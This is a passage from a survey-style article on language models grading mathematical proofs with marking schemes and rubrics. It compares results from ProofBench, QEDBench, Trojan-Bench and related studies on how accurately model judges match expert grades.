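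The judges can miss such errors too. Another problem was to find the smallest $C$ with $x(x-y)(z-x)\le C$ when all three variables lie between 0 and 1. One solution set $y=z=1$ "without loss of generality" and found that the expression then lies between $-4/27$ and 0. It then gave the answer $C=4/27$, which is correct and is attained at $x=2/3$, $y=0$, $z=1$, but the expression never reaches $4/27$ in the case the solution worked through. The logical-gap judge passed the solution because the derivatives were all there, and did not object to the restriction to $y=z=1$.

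That judge's prompt includes an instruction to leave special values to the toy-case judge. Such an instruction stops both judges from penalising the same flaw, but both may miss an error on the border between their criteria.

### Who writes a marking scheme

A marking scheme has to be written for each problem, whereas one list of error types can serve thousands of proofs. Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways to write a scheme: experts write it, a model drafts it and people revise it, or a model writes it alone. An expert can tell which step is the real obstacle, but has to spend time on each problem. A model can write schemes for thousands of problems, usually from a reference solution, but may give routine algebra as many points as the key idea. Having an expert revise a model's draft is a compromise, since correcting a draft usually takes less time than writing one.

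Having a second model review the rubrics would be cheaper still, but a test by Aich and colleagues gives a reason to keep a person involved. They planted faults in expert-written rubrics, such as duplicated criteria, missing criteria and vague language. They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the 480 damaged rubrics and the 60 originals, and asked it to name the fault in each, if any. It was right 56.7 percent of the time and recognised only 18 percent of the originals as sound. The 18 percent figure could be too harsh, because some of the originals may have had faults of their own.

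### How RefGrader builds and uses a scheme

Mahdavi and colleagues automated the whole process, apart from the reference solutions, which they collected from Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics. Their system, RefGrader, has five steps, each a single call to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. The model sorts the reference solutions into groups of similar approaches.
2. It finds the group closest to the proof it has to grade.
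3. It breaks the chosen reference solution into main steps, each built around an "aha moment" (a key insight), and smaller substeps.
4. It divides seven points among the main steps and sets rules for partial credit.
5. It looks for errors in the proof, both directly and by checking for contradictions with the reference solution. It then matches the correct and faulty parts to the scheme and decides on a grade.

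For √2 + √3, the key insight would be that squaring the sum leaves a single square root, √6.

The researchers tried two refinements. In the "approachability" version, the model rates how hard each main step is to think of, from 1 to 5, and distributes the points in proportion to the ratings. Three steps rated 1, 2 and 4 would get 1, 2 and 4 points. The "milestones" version rewards a proof for reaching the same intermediate statement as the reference solution, or an equivalent one.

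They tested the system on two collections. The first had 90 problems proposed for past International Mathematical Olympiads, each with a solution by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second, from MathArena, had solutions by a dozen models to 2025 Olympiad problems, with most of the zero-scoring solutions removed for balance. Human grades for the first collection ran from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted them to the seven-point scale. The table shows the average distance from the human grade.

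| Grader | MathArena | Olympiad shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no reference solution | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Reference solution, no marking scheme | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Basic marking scheme | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Scheme weighted by approachability | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Scheme based on milestones | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Both refinements together | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The simple grader did badly. On MathArena, giving every proof the average human grade would have produced an error of only 1.87 points. A reference solution alone helped little there, but a marking scheme helped a lot. Averaging repeated runs of the simple grader did not consistently improve its results, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain.

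Most of the improvement was in partial credit. The simple grader almost never gave less than 3 points, even to worthless proofs, and the marking schemes corrected much of that. But all the graders, including the simple one, were good at telling complete proofs from incomplete ones, so the marking schemes added less than the table suggests for anyone who only wants to know whether a proof works. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the shortlist proofs that it graded, which may have affected its marks for them.

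Like ProofGrader, RefGrader produces a single final grade, in the same call that compares the proof with the scheme. Its results therefore support writing the criteria down, but they don't test adding up separately recorded marks.

### Evidence from medicine

The same distinction matters for a frequently cited result from outside mathematics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items from a reference answer and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, a judge used the rubric to score the small model's answers.

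Scale AI, the company behind the study, reports that a model trained with rubrics scored 0.3194 on 1,000 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench, 28 percent higher than the 0.2489 scored by a model trained with a single rating and no rubric. But the judge for the better model also gave a single rating, marking the whole answer from 1 to 10 after reading all the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up separate yes-or-no verdicts with fixed weights. This method did slightly less well overall, and they call it potentially brittle.

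A further experiment, with training questions from HealthBench itself, compared different rubric authors. In every row, the judge gave a single rating.

| What the judge read besides the question and answer | HealthBench score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |
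| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

When a model had a reference answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. When it didn't, its rubrics helped roughly as much as showing the judge the reference answer. This suggests that much of a good rubric's value comes from the expert knowledge behind it. Generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for the particular question, which is evidence against using only a list of general qualities.

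HealthBench scores answers with physician-written rubrics, so it may favour models trained on rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues also found a smaller gain, up to 7 percent, on a multiple-choice science test. Neither test involved proofs, which a single false step can invalidate, whereas an answer to a medical question can lack one useful fact and still help the patient.

### Proofs that take another route

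A marking scheme can still favour the route its author expected, as the shorter proof about √2 + √3 showed. Aich and colleagues list this rigidity among nine ways a rubric can fail.

Supporters reply that a judge can map equivalent steps onto the scheme, and RefGrader's milestones version is designed to do this. A scheme could give points for "showing that a rational sum would force a known irrational number to be rational" instead of for proving that √6 is irrational, and both the longer and the shorter proof would qualify. RefGrader also starts from several reference solutions and picks the group closest to the proof, so an unusual route is a problem only if no reference solution uses it.

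Some proofs share no intermediate step with the expected one. If $r=\sqrt2+\sqrt3$, then $r^2-5=2\sqrt6$, and squaring again gives $r^4-10r^2+1=0$. By the rational root theorem, the only rational numbers that could satisfy it are 1 and −1, and both give −8 instead of 0. So $r$ is irrational. This argument never uses the irrationality of another number, and no line in either version of the scheme fits it. A judge can still award full marks if its instructions allow them for any correct proof, but it has to check the whole argument without the scheme's help.

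## Do marking schemes bring judges closer to expert grades?

RefGrader graded more accurately with a marking scheme, but Mahdavi and colleagues tested only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ma and colleagues compared six judges on ProofBench, their collection of 435 model-written proofs, and varied what each judge could read.

### How experts graded ProofBench

ProofBench contains 145 problems from 2022 to 2025, taken from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85 percent of them reasonable and high-quality.

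One marking scheme, for a 2025 problem about the roots of a polynomial, divides seven points among four steps. A proof that stops after the second step can get at most 3 points, and a proof with a flawed lemma in the last step can get at most 5. The scheme gives no points for merely stating a theorem.

Experts then graded each proof from 0 to 7, using the scheme as a detailed guide but giving credit for other valid methods. They could also consult an AI-generated judgment. If they relied on it, their grades may be closer to a model's than independent grades would be.

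The mean grade was 2.38 and the median was 1. A judge that gave every proof a 1 would therefore be off by 1.38 to 2.38 points on average, depending on how many proofs scored 0.

### What a marking scheme adds

The table shows how far each judge's grade was from the experts' grade on average, in points.

| Judge | Nothing | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
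| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme helped every judge, and helped more than a reference solution did. Without either, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did worse than a judge that gives every proof a 1.

Marking schemes help partly by showing judges what each grade means. The prompt for judges without a scheme assigned grades of 3 and 4 to proofs with some key ideas but serious errors, while the experts usually graded partial progress between 1 and 3. A judge could therefore see the same flaws as the experts and still grade too high. With no scheme or reference, o3 overgraded by 0.92 points on average. When it had both, its bias almost disappeared.

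Kendall's tau measures how closely two graders agree on the order of proofs, so this kind of uniform overgrading doesn't affect it. Tau is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With both documents, o3's tau rose only from 0.44 to 0.50, so probably much of its improvement was in calibration. DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.10 to 0.43, so the documents also improved its ranking of the proofs.

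The marking scheme and reference solution sometimes helped o3 find errors too. Without them, it gave one Putnam proof 7 points. With both, it noticed that a key inequality fails in some cases and gave the proof 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without these documents differed most, by at least four points. About 80 percent had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. These were the most extreme cases, so they don't show how often a scheme or a reference solution helps in this way.

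Every judge except o3 did worse with both documents than with the scheme alone, probably because the prompt let judges with both treat the scheme as advice, while judges with only the scheme had to follow it exactly. When Ma and colleagues told judges with both to follow the scheme strictly, Gemini's error fell from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27. But o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.10, perhaps because o3 was better at applying the scheme flexibly.

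ProofGrader, the final system, uses o3 with both documents and the flexible prompt. Its output is still one number, the median of five runs, with a mean absolute error of 0.926. Individual runs averaged 0.981, so taking the median helped only a little. The researchers also tried using two calls, the first to decide whether the proof was correct and list its errors, and the second to grade it. This made o4-mini more accurate and o3 less accurate.

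### Sharing the experts' scheme

The judges in these tests read the same schemes the experts had used. To see how much this mattered, Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes with the same prompt, then gave o3 the new schemes and the reference solutions.

| What o3 read besides the problem and proof | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Reference solution only | 1.33 |
| Reference solution and a scheme by o3 | 1.20 |
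| Reference solution and a new scheme by Gemini | 1.16 |
| Reference solution and the experts' scheme | 0.96 |

About half the benefit of adding a scheme disappeared when it wasn't the one the experts had used.

A new scheme can be as sound as the earlier one but divide the points differently. The earlier scheme for √2 + √3 gave 2 points for showing that √6 would be rational if the sum were, and 4 for proving that √6 is irrational. A new scheme might reverse those amounts. A proof that completes only the first step would get 2 points from a grader using the earlier scheme and 4 from a grader using the new one, even though both agree about the mathematics.

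The errors of 1.16 and 1.20 are probably a better guide than 0.96 to o3's accuracy on a new problem that no expert has graded. Although the experts didn't follow their marking schemes rigidly, giving the judge the same scheme still brought its grades noticeably closer to theirs.

### Is it the scheme or the scale?

When selecting the best of 16 proofs, ProofGrader chose proofs that averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for the pass/fail judge and 4.62 for the proofs the experts graded highest. ProofGrader thus closed 78 percent of the gap between the other two averages. Some of that gain may come from the finer scale and some from the marking scheme.

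Ma and colleagues used o3 for all their graders, which helps separate the effect of a finer scale from that of a marking scheme. They tested pass/fail judges and 0–7 judges, each with and without a reference solution. The 0–7 judges picked much better proofs, so a finer scale helps even without a marking scheme. Giving the 0–7 judges a scheme improved their picks further. Neither pass/fail judge had a scheme, so the experiment doesn't show how much one would have helped them.

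A finer scale helps with selection because it breaks ties. Suppose experts would give a 1 to 14 of the 16 proofs and a 6 to the other two, which have minor errors. A strict pass/fail judge correctly fails all 16 and then has to pick one at random, which gets about 1.6 points on average. A good 0–7 judge picks one of the two better proofs and gets 6.

Averaging a pass/fail judge's verdicts over several runs, as Yang and colleagues did with ProofRM, would make it a fairer opponent for ProofGrader.

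### ProofGrader's mistakes

ProofGrader's grades were more than a point too high for 10.8 percent of proofs and more than a point too low for 12.2 percent. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' grade by two points or more.

ProofGrader's most worrying mistake was treating a fatal gap as a minor omission. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 reduced the problem to a claim that an expression is never negative, but it is negative for some values, so the approach fails. ProofGrader often treats such false claims as true but poorly justified, and gives partial credit for the rest of the proof.

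A judge might take one point off the false proof about √2 + √3 because it doesn't prove that the sum of two irrational numbers is always irrational. But that claim is false, so it can't be proved. A marking scheme can set the penalty for a minor gap, but the judge still has to recognise whether the gap is minor.

The marking scheme can also cause grading errors. ProofGrader sometimes gave high grades to proofs that had the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. It also accepted elaborate methods without checking that they applied.

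Some of ProofGrader's low grades came from counting the same error twice. A proof could lose the points for several steps because of an error and then receive a separate deduction for it. ProofGrader also marked down some correct proofs because the model had first tried an approach that failed, whereas the experts graded the final argument.

### QEDBench and university mathematics

Competition problems have official solutions and an established grading tradition. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) instead tested judges on 272 university-level problems in ten subjects, including analysis, algebra and graph theory. Five models attempted each problem, and seven models graded the resulting proofs. For comparison, 48 human experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9.

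Most of the judges' large errors were grades that were too generous. In the subject where each judge inflated grades most, the average inflation was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen and Llama, that subject was combinatorics. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 too low, perhaps because they penalised proofs for omitting standard steps that experts allow them to skip.

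A judge can make these errors and still have an overall pass rate close to the experts'. The experts passed 67.7 percent of proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 came closest with 72.2 percent. But it accepted 39.6 percent of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3 percent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would accept about 128 of the 323 flawed ones and reject about 83 of the 677 sound ones, so the errors largely cancel in the total. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, still accepted 38.0 percent of the flawed proofs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8 percent.

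Gonzalez and colleagues also compared two rubrics, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and human experts revised. The expert rubric lets a proof skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric penalises a proof for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The human graders used only the expert rubric, while the judges used both.

| Rubric given to GPT-5.2 Pro | Correlation with experts | Mean absolute error (0–1 scale) |
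|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Course-specific | 0.67 | 0.14 |

They call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that more detailed prompts will bring diminishing returns. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The judge had a rubric in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of having one. Proofs that skip no steps and use no advanced theorems should also get similar grades under both rubrics. Because the experts graded by the expert rubric, a judge that followed the course-specific one perfectly should agree with them less. The result does suggest that GPT-5.2 Pro mostly kept to its own standard of correctness when the instructions changed.

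In another test, judges had to give each proof a strict pass or fail. They showed the same pattern of leniency and were no better at rejecting bad proofs, which suggests that the six-level scale wasn't causing the leniency. A finer scale can still help a judge choose between proofs.

### Accurate averages and inaccurate grades

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that its automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, agreed closely with experts, but that leading models did poorly on IMO-GradingBench, its test of grading ability. These two results seem hard to reconcile.

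ProofAutoGrader is Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. The researchers used it to grade proofs by 14 public models on 30 basic and 30 advanced problems. The correlation between its average grade for each model and the experts' average was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. For 170 internal systems on the advanced problems, the correlation was 0.87.

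IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs for the advanced problems. The judge sees only the problem and the proof, and rates the proof as correct, almost correct, partially correct or incorrect. The four categories are about equally common, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 44.3 percent of the time, and o3, the most accurate judge, was right 54.0 percent of the time. Gemini's mean absolute error was 30.2 percent of the scale, or about 2.1 points out of 7. Ma and colleagues found almost the same error for Gemini without a marking scheme or reference.

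The missing guidelines probably explain part of the difference between the two results, but Luong and colleagues point out that averaging matters too. Suppose a grader's errors on individual proofs are independent, average to zero and have a standard deviation of 2 points. Its average error over 30 proofs then has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{30}\approx0.37$ points. A grader can therefore rank models well even if it is often wrong about individual proofs.

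That is fine for comparing models, but less so for checking whether a particular proof is right. Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct but unusual proofs. They recommend using it alongside human graders.

### Why judges struggle with students' answers

All the proofs so far came from models. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and 224 answers by models to the same problems. Human experts graded both sets. The judges then graded them using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme, and gave each answer one total score.

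| Judge | Model-written answers graded wrong by two or more points (percent) | Students' answers graded wrong by two or more points (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4 | 48.7 |

Every judge did worse on the students' answers, although the scheme was clear enough for experts to apply consistently. When a second expert regraded 50 students' answers with the same scheme, the two experts gave the same score 82 percent of the time and never differed by two points or more.

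One possible reason is that students make less familiar mistakes than models do. Mao and colleagues used a small language model to measure how predictable each step in a faulty passage was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. The models' errors also fell into tighter groups of similar mistakes. These results fit the difference in grading accuracy but don't prove what caused it, since an unexpected step can still be easy to recognize as wrong.

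Untidy writing doesn't seem to be the main cause of Gemini's grading errors. The researchers took 72 students' answers that Gemini had misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. Gemini was still wrong by at least two points on 88.9 percent of them. The small improvement may be partly due to chance, because the researchers chose only answers that Gemini had already misgraded.

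Changing the prompt didn't make judges reliably match expert grades either. Telling Gemini to verify the answer before scoring it raised the share of large errors from 28.7 to 34.8 percent. Mao and colleagues also gave judges two graded answers to the same problem as examples, but Gemini and Qwen still matched the experts' exact score less than 40 percent of the time.

### Why the studies disagree

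The strength of the judge explains some of the differences between these results. In an early test on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) gave three models the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of grading. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 still consistently overrated the proofs, while o4-mini came much closer to the human grades. On ProofBench, Llama-3.1-70B had an error of 3.19 points even with a scheme, which is larger than the error from giving every proof a 1.

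A marking scheme can make up for much of the difference in strength between judges that are able to use one. DeepSeek-R1's error on ProofBench was 1.16 points larger than o3's without a scheme, but only 0.23 points larger when both had one. Giving DeepSeek-R1 a scheme reduced error more than switching to o3 without one, although Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters far more than what it reads.

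The content of the scheme matters too. A ProofBench scheme gives points for particular steps and caps the grade when a proof stops early, so it can correct a judge that is too generous with partial credit. The QEDBench comparison mainly changed how much a proof could assume without proof, and there is no reason to expect the same improvement from that change.

The proofs also differ in quality. Most ProofBench proofs score low, so an overgenerous judge mainly gives bad proofs too much partial credit. In QEDBench, about two-thirds of the proofs pass, and the harder task is noticing a flaw in a proof that looks nearly right. Very weak proofs are easier to grade. Ma and colleagues tested ProofGrader on proofs by two small models, about 70 percent of which deserved a 0. Its average error was 0.43 points, but giving every proof a 0 would have produced an average error of only 0.85.

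A judge may also have trouble grading problems that it can't solve. On problems where o3's own proof had scored 2 or less, o3 overgraded by 1.4 points on average when it had no marking scheme or reference.

### Agreeing with experts and finding errors

GPT-5.2 Pro's error on QEDBench was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.9 points out of 7. That is close to ProofGrader's error on ProofBench. Yet GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38 percent of the flawed proofs.

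Both can be true because a small difference in grade can separate a valid proof from an invalid one. In QEDBench, Gonzalez and colleagues found many proofs around the 0.75 level that were well structured but had a subtle, fatal gap. A judge that gives such a proof 0.9 is off by only 0.15 but has accepted an invalid proof.

Suppose experts give four proofs scores of 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and only the first two pass. Judge A scores them 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.25. Its mean absolute error is only about 0.04, but it passes the third proof, which should fail. Judge B scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. It passes only the correct two, but its mean absolute error is 0.275. Judge A looks much better if the only measure is agreement with the experts' grades.

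A judge can also find an error and still give the wrong grade. One student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin2x$ instead of $\sin2x$. Gemini 3 Pro called this a "major error" but gave the answer 11 out of 14, because the later work was consistent with the wrong formula. The expert gave it 2. Of the 64 large disagreements that Mao and colleagues examined for Gemini, 26 were mainly about how severely to penalise a mistake.

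Ma and colleagues use an example from the 2025 IMO to show the advantage of a finer scale. Experts and the 0–7 judge both gave a proof 6 out of 7, and the judge noted a minor arithmetic slip. The pass/fail judge rejected the proof because of an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. The 6 is more useful for choosing the best of several attempts, since the proof is nearly correct. But someone who wants to rely on the proof as written also needs to know which lines are false. To measure how well judges find such lines, researchers need proofs with known errors and a record of which errors each judge identified.

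## Do criteria help a judge find the error?

Ospanov and colleagues built such a test from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They planted errors by hand, mostly logical gaps, misapplied theorems and mistaken concepts. They called the resulting 48 solutions Trojan-Bench. Each judge graded them from 0 to 7, either with a reference solution and marking scheme or with neither.

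### Grading proofs with planted errors

The table shows results for nine of the judges, using each judge's average grade over 16 runs. Kappa measures agreement with the experts, and a positive bias means overgrading.

| Judge | Kappa with both documents | Kappa with neither | Bias with both | Bias with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning on) | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
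| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning on) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.23 | −0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.98 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | 0.53 | 1.50 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.83 | −0.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.92 | −0.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | 2.92 | 1.04 |

No judge matched the kappa of 0.76 between the two human annotators. The best judge with both documents reached 0.69, and the best with neither reached 0.53. Using each judge's most frequent grade, Ospanov and colleagues found that the documents raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Four of the nine judges in the table did worse with the documents, including GPT-5-mini, which was the best judge without them.

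This may be because most judges graded too high with the documents but too low or about right without them, as the bias column shows. Ma and colleagues saw the opposite on ProofBench, where the documents almost eliminated o3's overgrading. The difference is probably due to the proofs. Many ProofBench proofs make little real progress, so the scheme gives a judge reasons to withhold points. Trojan-Bench solutions started out correct, so they usually contain something resembling every item in the scheme.

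### Credit for steps that depend on an error

To find out how a marking scheme could make grading worse, Ospanov and colleagues examined six cases, two each from Qwen3-8B, GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5. They chose the cases where the documents had inflated each model's grade most, so the cases illustrate the failure but don't show how common it is.

Two of them concern a problem about cupcakes arranged in a circle. Each of $n$ people gives every cupcake a score of zero or more, and can cut the circle into $n$ runs of neighbouring cupcakes that each total at least 1 by that person's scores. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be shared out so that everyone gets at least 1 by their own scores.

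The expected proof links each person to the runs that person would accept, then uses Hall's theorem. By this theorem, everyone can have a different run exactly when every group of people is linked to at least as many runs as it has members.

One flawed solution linked people to single cupcakes worth at least 1 to them, instead of to runs of cupcakes. Suppose two people both value each of four cupcakes at 0.5. Giving each person two cupcakes satisfies both. But no single cupcake is worth 1, so the solution's diagram has no links, and Hall's theorem can't be used to match anyone.

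The experts gave this solution 0. Without the documents, GPT-5-mini gave it an average of 0.75 and identified the faulty links as the fatal flaw. With the documents, its average rose to 5.62. It still identified the definition as wrong, but it gave partial credit for applying Hall's theorem and for reducing the problem to a smaller one, even while noting that both steps relied on that definition.

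GPT-5-mini found the error when it had the scheme, but didn't trace the error's consequences through the proof. Kimi K2.5 did worse on a flawed solution to the same problem. Without the documents, its scores averaged 0.69 and it criticised the way the solution set up its links. With them, it accepted the setup and gave full marks in all 16 runs.

Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to how the scheme divides the grading. Their results use only the total grade, but their standard prompt for judges with a scheme asks for points and a reason for each item. A weak judge can see "Hall's theorem" in both the proof and the scheme and award the points without checking whether the theorem applies. A judge without a scheme has to give one grade to the whole argument, which makes it harder to ignore an invalid first step.

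They say that larger models don't have this problem, but one of their cases suggests that Gemini 3 Pro does. The experts gave 0 to a solution to the cupcake problem that had the same kind of error. Gemini 3 Pro penalised the definition but gave full credit for the two later items, and its average grade was 5.25.

Asking for one total instead of points per item made little difference. The researchers gave four models the same documents with two prompts, their standard one and ProofGrader's, which calls for a written assessment and a single score. The table shows kappa for the most frequent grade over 16 runs.

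| Judge | Points for each item | One score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.41 |

This is close to a direct test of whether recording the parts separately helps, and it provides no evidence that it does. But the test isn't clean, because ProofGrader's prompt also tells the judge to list the checkpoints the proof has earned, so a judge may be adding up items either way. The standard prompt also includes a graded example.

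A larger change to the procedure helped more. In the researchers' method, MABGrader, the model writes a separate defence of each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how fair each defence is, rating the promising ones more often. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its average overgrading fell from 1.38 points to 0.34. To defend a 0 for the cupcake solution, the model had to argue that a valid theorem earns nothing when the solution applies it to a broken graph. Running the standard prompt 16 times and taking a vote didn't help, because the runs agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had less of a problem to begin with, and its kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

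Trojan-Bench covers only six problems, with an average of eight solutions each, so misunderstanding one problem can greatly reduce a judge's agreement. The researchers also planted the errors to match particular deductions in the marking schemes. That may favour judges given the scheme, which lists the steps where points can be lost. But the solutions keep much of the outline of a correct proof, which makes superficial matching unusually misleading. The results could therefore differ in either direction for naturally occurring errors.

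The judges with documents also received the reference solution and the scheme together, so the study can't separate their effects. Outside the case studies, it compares grades and doesn't count how often a judge identified the planted error.

### Checking every step

Researchers can also direct a judge's attention by dividing the proof into parts instead of dividing the grading standard into criteria. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, an NVIDIA-led study, tested this on 429 proofs from ProofBench. It counted a proof as valid if experts had given it at least 6 points out of 7.

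The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In one condition, it gave a verdict on the whole proof. In the other, it split the proof into steps and judged each step separately, with that step highlighted. The proof then passed only if every step passed.

The researchers measured precision (the share of accepted proofs that are valid) and recall (the share of valid proofs that the judge accepts). F1 combines the two.

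| Method | Precision (percent) | Recall (percent) | F1 (percent) | Correct verdicts (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 73.6 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 89.1 |
| Every step must pass | 89.4 | 36.4 | 51.7 | 85.1 |

The study concludes that whole-proof judging works best, and on F1 it clearly does. But the step-by-step judge did better for someone who mainly wants to keep flawed proofs out. The figures imply that about 94 of the 429 proofs were valid. The whole-proof judge accepted about 74 of those, along with 26 flawed proofs. The step-by-step judge accepted only 4 flawed proofs, but it also rejected most of the valid ones, accepting just 34.

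Some of those rejections may have been for real faults. The study counts a proof with 6 points as valid, though such a proof typically has a minor error. The whole-proof prompt included an instruction to overlook small slips, but under a rule that every step must pass, one slip can be enough to reject the proof.

### What a reference or a stricter prompt adds

The NVIDIA study also reports that adding a reference proof or rubric brings no significant gain, but its detailed results are less uniform. The table shows F1 with and without a rubric on ProofBench and on VerProofArena, a set of 204 proofs of problems from three 2025 competitions.

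| Judge | Proofs | F1 without a rubric (percent) | F1 with a rubric (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | ProofBench | 54.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | ProofBench | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | VerProofArena | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | VerProofArena | 63.1 | 61.4 |

Qwen3-30B gained 16 points on ProofBench with the marking schemes, about ten times the variation between repeated runs, so the gain is unlikely to be just noise. However, the experts had used the same schemes, and Ma and colleagues' experiment with new schemes suggests that this inflates the benefit. On VerProofArena, where valid proofs are scarce, the rubric made almost no difference.

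The general instructions sometimes mattered much more than the rubric. A stricter prompt, with no information about the specific problem, raised Qwen3-30B's F1 on VerProofArena from 37.2 to 69.3 percent. It tells the judge to distinguish errors that break the argument from steps that only lack justification. Once the judge finds a breaking error, it must not check steps that rely on it and should look only for parts that don't. An instruction like this addresses the mistake GPT-5-mini made with the cupcake solution.

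The same prompt made GPT-OSS-120B too strict. On VerProofArena, its precision rose from 46.3 to 94.1 percent, but its recall fell from 99.2 to 45.1 percent. Instructions that correct one judge's leniency can therefore make another judge reject valid proofs.

Training can also make a judge stricter without making it better at mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on proofs with human verdicts, and its F1 on VerProofArena rose from 37.2 to 68.8 percent. They then tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers, where half of the solutions had the wrong answer. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer was 60.4 percent before training and 62.6 percent after, a difference within the normal variation between runs. They infer that training mainly calibrated the judge's verdicts.

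Even a strong judge with a reference solution can miss errors. The researchers asked GPT-5 to judge 48 attempts by GPT-OSS at the two hardest problems they tried from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Neither showing it a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

Ma and colleagues found that a 0–7 judge picks better proofs than a pass/fail judge. When the NVIDIA researchers averaged 32 judgments per proof, the 0–7 scale was no longer consistently better at finding a correct proof, but it was still better at finding the best of several flawed ones. Adding a reference proof or rubric didn't improve the choice with either scale. One of the two test sets had only 29 problems, so small differences there mean little.

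### Rejecting a proof when any check finds a fault

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a strict rule in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their method checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. They reason that a judge often notices a subtle error in only a few of its readings, so a majority vote would miss it.

The researchers tried three versions of the check. The simplest checks the whole proof repeatedly. Another divides the proof into short blocks of lines and has the judge focus on one block at a time. The version that worked best combines the two, starting with the whole proof and then moving to halves and quarters. A 24-line proof, for example, could get one check of the whole, two checks of 12 lines and four of 6 lines. If any check in a round finds an error, the proof fails and the judge skips the remaining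 rounds, so an obviously bad proof takes few checks to reject.

The researchers tested this version on the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The figures for a single check follow from the rates they report.

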